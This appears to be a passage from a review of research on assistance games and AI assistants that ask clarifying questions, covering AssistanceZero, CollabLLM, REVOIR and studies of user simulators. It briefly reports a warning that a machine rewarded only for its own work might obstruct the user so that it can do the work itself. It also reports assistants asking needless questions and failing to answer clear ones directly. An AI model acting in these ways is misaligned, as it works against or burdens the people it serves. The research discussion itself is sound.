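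The obstacle is computational and doesn't come from hidden information, since a single planner who controlled both players and knew exactly how common each type was would face it too. It matters only for large games, because with two buttons and three roads anyone can check every menu.

### Risk and changing preferences

Assistance regret adds up rewards over rounds, so it does not depend on who receives them. The menu with roads A and B serves five types in six and comfortably exceeds the guarantee, but passengers of type 6 never get a road that suits them. A machine that was averse to user risk would take this into account. The sum also cannot represent a user's concern about how much her rewards vary from one round to the next. It can still account for her dislike of an uncertain journey if the reward for each trip already reflects it.

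The other major assumption is that the user's types do not respond to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without it, low regret can be impossible. Suppose there are three types, the user has two signals, and the machine earns 1 if it identifies her type and 0 otherwise. However the two players randomise, they will identify at least one type no more than half the time. An opponent who knows their strategies can choose such a type in every round. In hindsight, a fixed pair of strategies that ignored the rarest type would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so the players fall short by at least one-sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

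This calculation compares the players' reward with the full reward of the best pair. If the comparison is with 63% of that reward, the same argument works only with five or more types. The opponent is also deliberately hostile, whereas a listener whose taste shifts with what a music service plays is not trying to defeat the service. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every way preferences might respond, but a machine could still serve users whose preferences respond in milder or more predictable ways.

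### From learning a reward to assisting

Designers of assistants usually simplify the problem by fixing a model of how the user behaves and finding the machine's best response to it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) showed that this reduces the game to an ordinary single-agent POMDP. They compared assistance with *reward learning*, in which a machine first learns what the user wants and then acts on it. An assistant does both with a single strategy, so it can start on whatever every type of user would want and delay its questions until the answers matter. They made the case for assistance in principle, at a time when people could solve only games with few user types and simple settings.

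*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger game, a simplified version of Minecraft, the video game about building with blocks. The user and the machine can both place and break blocks to build a house, but only the user can see the plan. Each correct change earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The machine needs to know little about the house to dig the foundations, but a lot to add the decorations.

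PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Most blocks that an untrained machine places are wrong, so the machine learned to build almost nothing. Even after careful tuning, it contributed only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the machine only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such a machine might gain by keeping the user from working so that it could do the work itself.

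AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, separates predicting from acting. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating possible continuations of a game. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the user will do next, and the machine uses these predictions to plan. With the same simulated user, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the user's actions from 200 to 158. Both methods played the same assistance game, so this improvement came from the algorithm.

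The choice of simulated user mattered as well. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that only tried to maximise reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann-rational choice, predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that imitated the recordings and planned ahead. This is a reason for caution about the many results in this field that assume a Boltzmann-rational user.

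They then compared the assistant with two others. One resembled an autocomplete tool. It had learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and acted when it was confident about what the user would do next. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper. These were the results with a simulated user:

| Assistant | User's actions | Share of the house built by the machine |
|---|---|---|
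| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if a wall was too high and the user broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the row.

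The study shows that a machine can be useful in an assistance game with an enormous number of types, but it is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than other training methods. The imitator learned from only about nine recorded sessions with a human helper, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation and was scored against the true plan. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but did not test RLHF. RLHF needs people to compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

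### Language models that ask

Developers typically train chatbots to give replies that people like immediately, which discourages the chatbots from asking questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. It has a second language model play the user for a few more turns, then rates the conversation on task success, length and how engaging it was. It uses these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

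In their study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. People using the instructed model took longer than those using the original, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

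The trained model also sometimes asked unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it failed to answer 28% of clear ones directly, up from 10%.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to choose its questions more carefully. They removed some of the details from detailed image descriptions and had the model ask a simulated user about what was missing. The simulated user answered only what it was asked and might run out of patience. The model's reward was the share of missing details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image significantly better than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

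Besides asking or guessing, a machine can give several answers at once, one for each interpretation, and let the user pick the relevant one, as the assistant can in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025). It can also act and wait for the user to correct it, as the taxi does when it announces a default. At the fork with 70% tolerant passengers, a question was worth up to 1.4 when passengers could not override the taxi, but it is worth only 0.3 if they can override a RISKY default at a loss of 1.

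Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a language model assistant called REVOIR. They define the conversation as an assistance game. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants and gives each one a weight. It then predicts how she would answer a question and how she would correct an action, and estimates the value of asking and of acting, minus the effort each would require of her. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

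On a household planning task, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained for the task, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. When the user could easily correct answers, REVOIR often skipped questions that would have added nothing. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, so models may not learn when to ask through more reasoning alone. But language models played all the users, and the next study suggests that results like these may not carry over to people.

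### Does the improvement come from the game, the horizon or the data?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a person. Another had been further trained on what real people wrote to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote documents while comparing two assistants' replies side by side.

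| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real users | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 51% |
| Model trained on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58% |

Practice with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model by 20 points, but people could not tell the difference. Using a larger role-playing model did not help significantly, while using a larger simulator trained on real users did. All the trained assistants had learned from whole conversations, so the advantage of the one that practiced with this simulator came from better data about users.

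This seems to conflict with the CollabLLM study, which used a role-playing simulator and still found a benefit. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wu and colleagues trained a larger model and directly rewarded short, engaging conversations. Their participants also worked with one assistant throughout and rated the finished document, while those of Suh and colleagues picked the better reply at every turn. People choosing between replies might prefer a mediocre draft to a good question, even if the question would lead to a better document later. The image study also succeeded with a simulated user who had no special training, perhaps because questions about a picture have right answers, which leave less room for unrealistic behaviour. Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended tasks such as creative writing and made no significant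 difference in mathematics and coding.

There is better evidence that planning further ahead helps, at least in simulation. Wu and colleagues trained versions of their model that looked zero, one, two or three turns ahead, with the same kinds of reward. Looking ahead improved the documents and made the conversations shorter and more engaging. The gains over the instructed model were modest in absolute terms. For example, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

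These assistants take two ideas from assistance games, the hidden goal and the shared reward, but mostly leave out the strategic user, who changes what she does because the machine is learning from it. AssistanceZero plans using a fixed model of the user. The language models' simulated users react to what the assistant says, but they do not choose their words to teach it. The benefit of treating the user as a player is therefore harder to find in these systems.

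Malik and colleagues isolated the user's contribution in the cooking task by comparing the optimal pair of strategies with a user who acts alone and a literal machine that responds as well as it can. The optimal pair always made the right dish, while the other pair failed up to half the time. In another test, with four recipes, they averaged over machines that expected different kinds of user. Users who taught got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when they made mistakes. Users who acted alone got it about 70% of the time if they made no mistakes and about 40% if they did. The task and horizon were the same for both kinds of user, so the difference came from the teaching. But these users were programs, and the only test with people was a small pilot study, whose results Malik and colleagues describe as encouraging but very preliminary.
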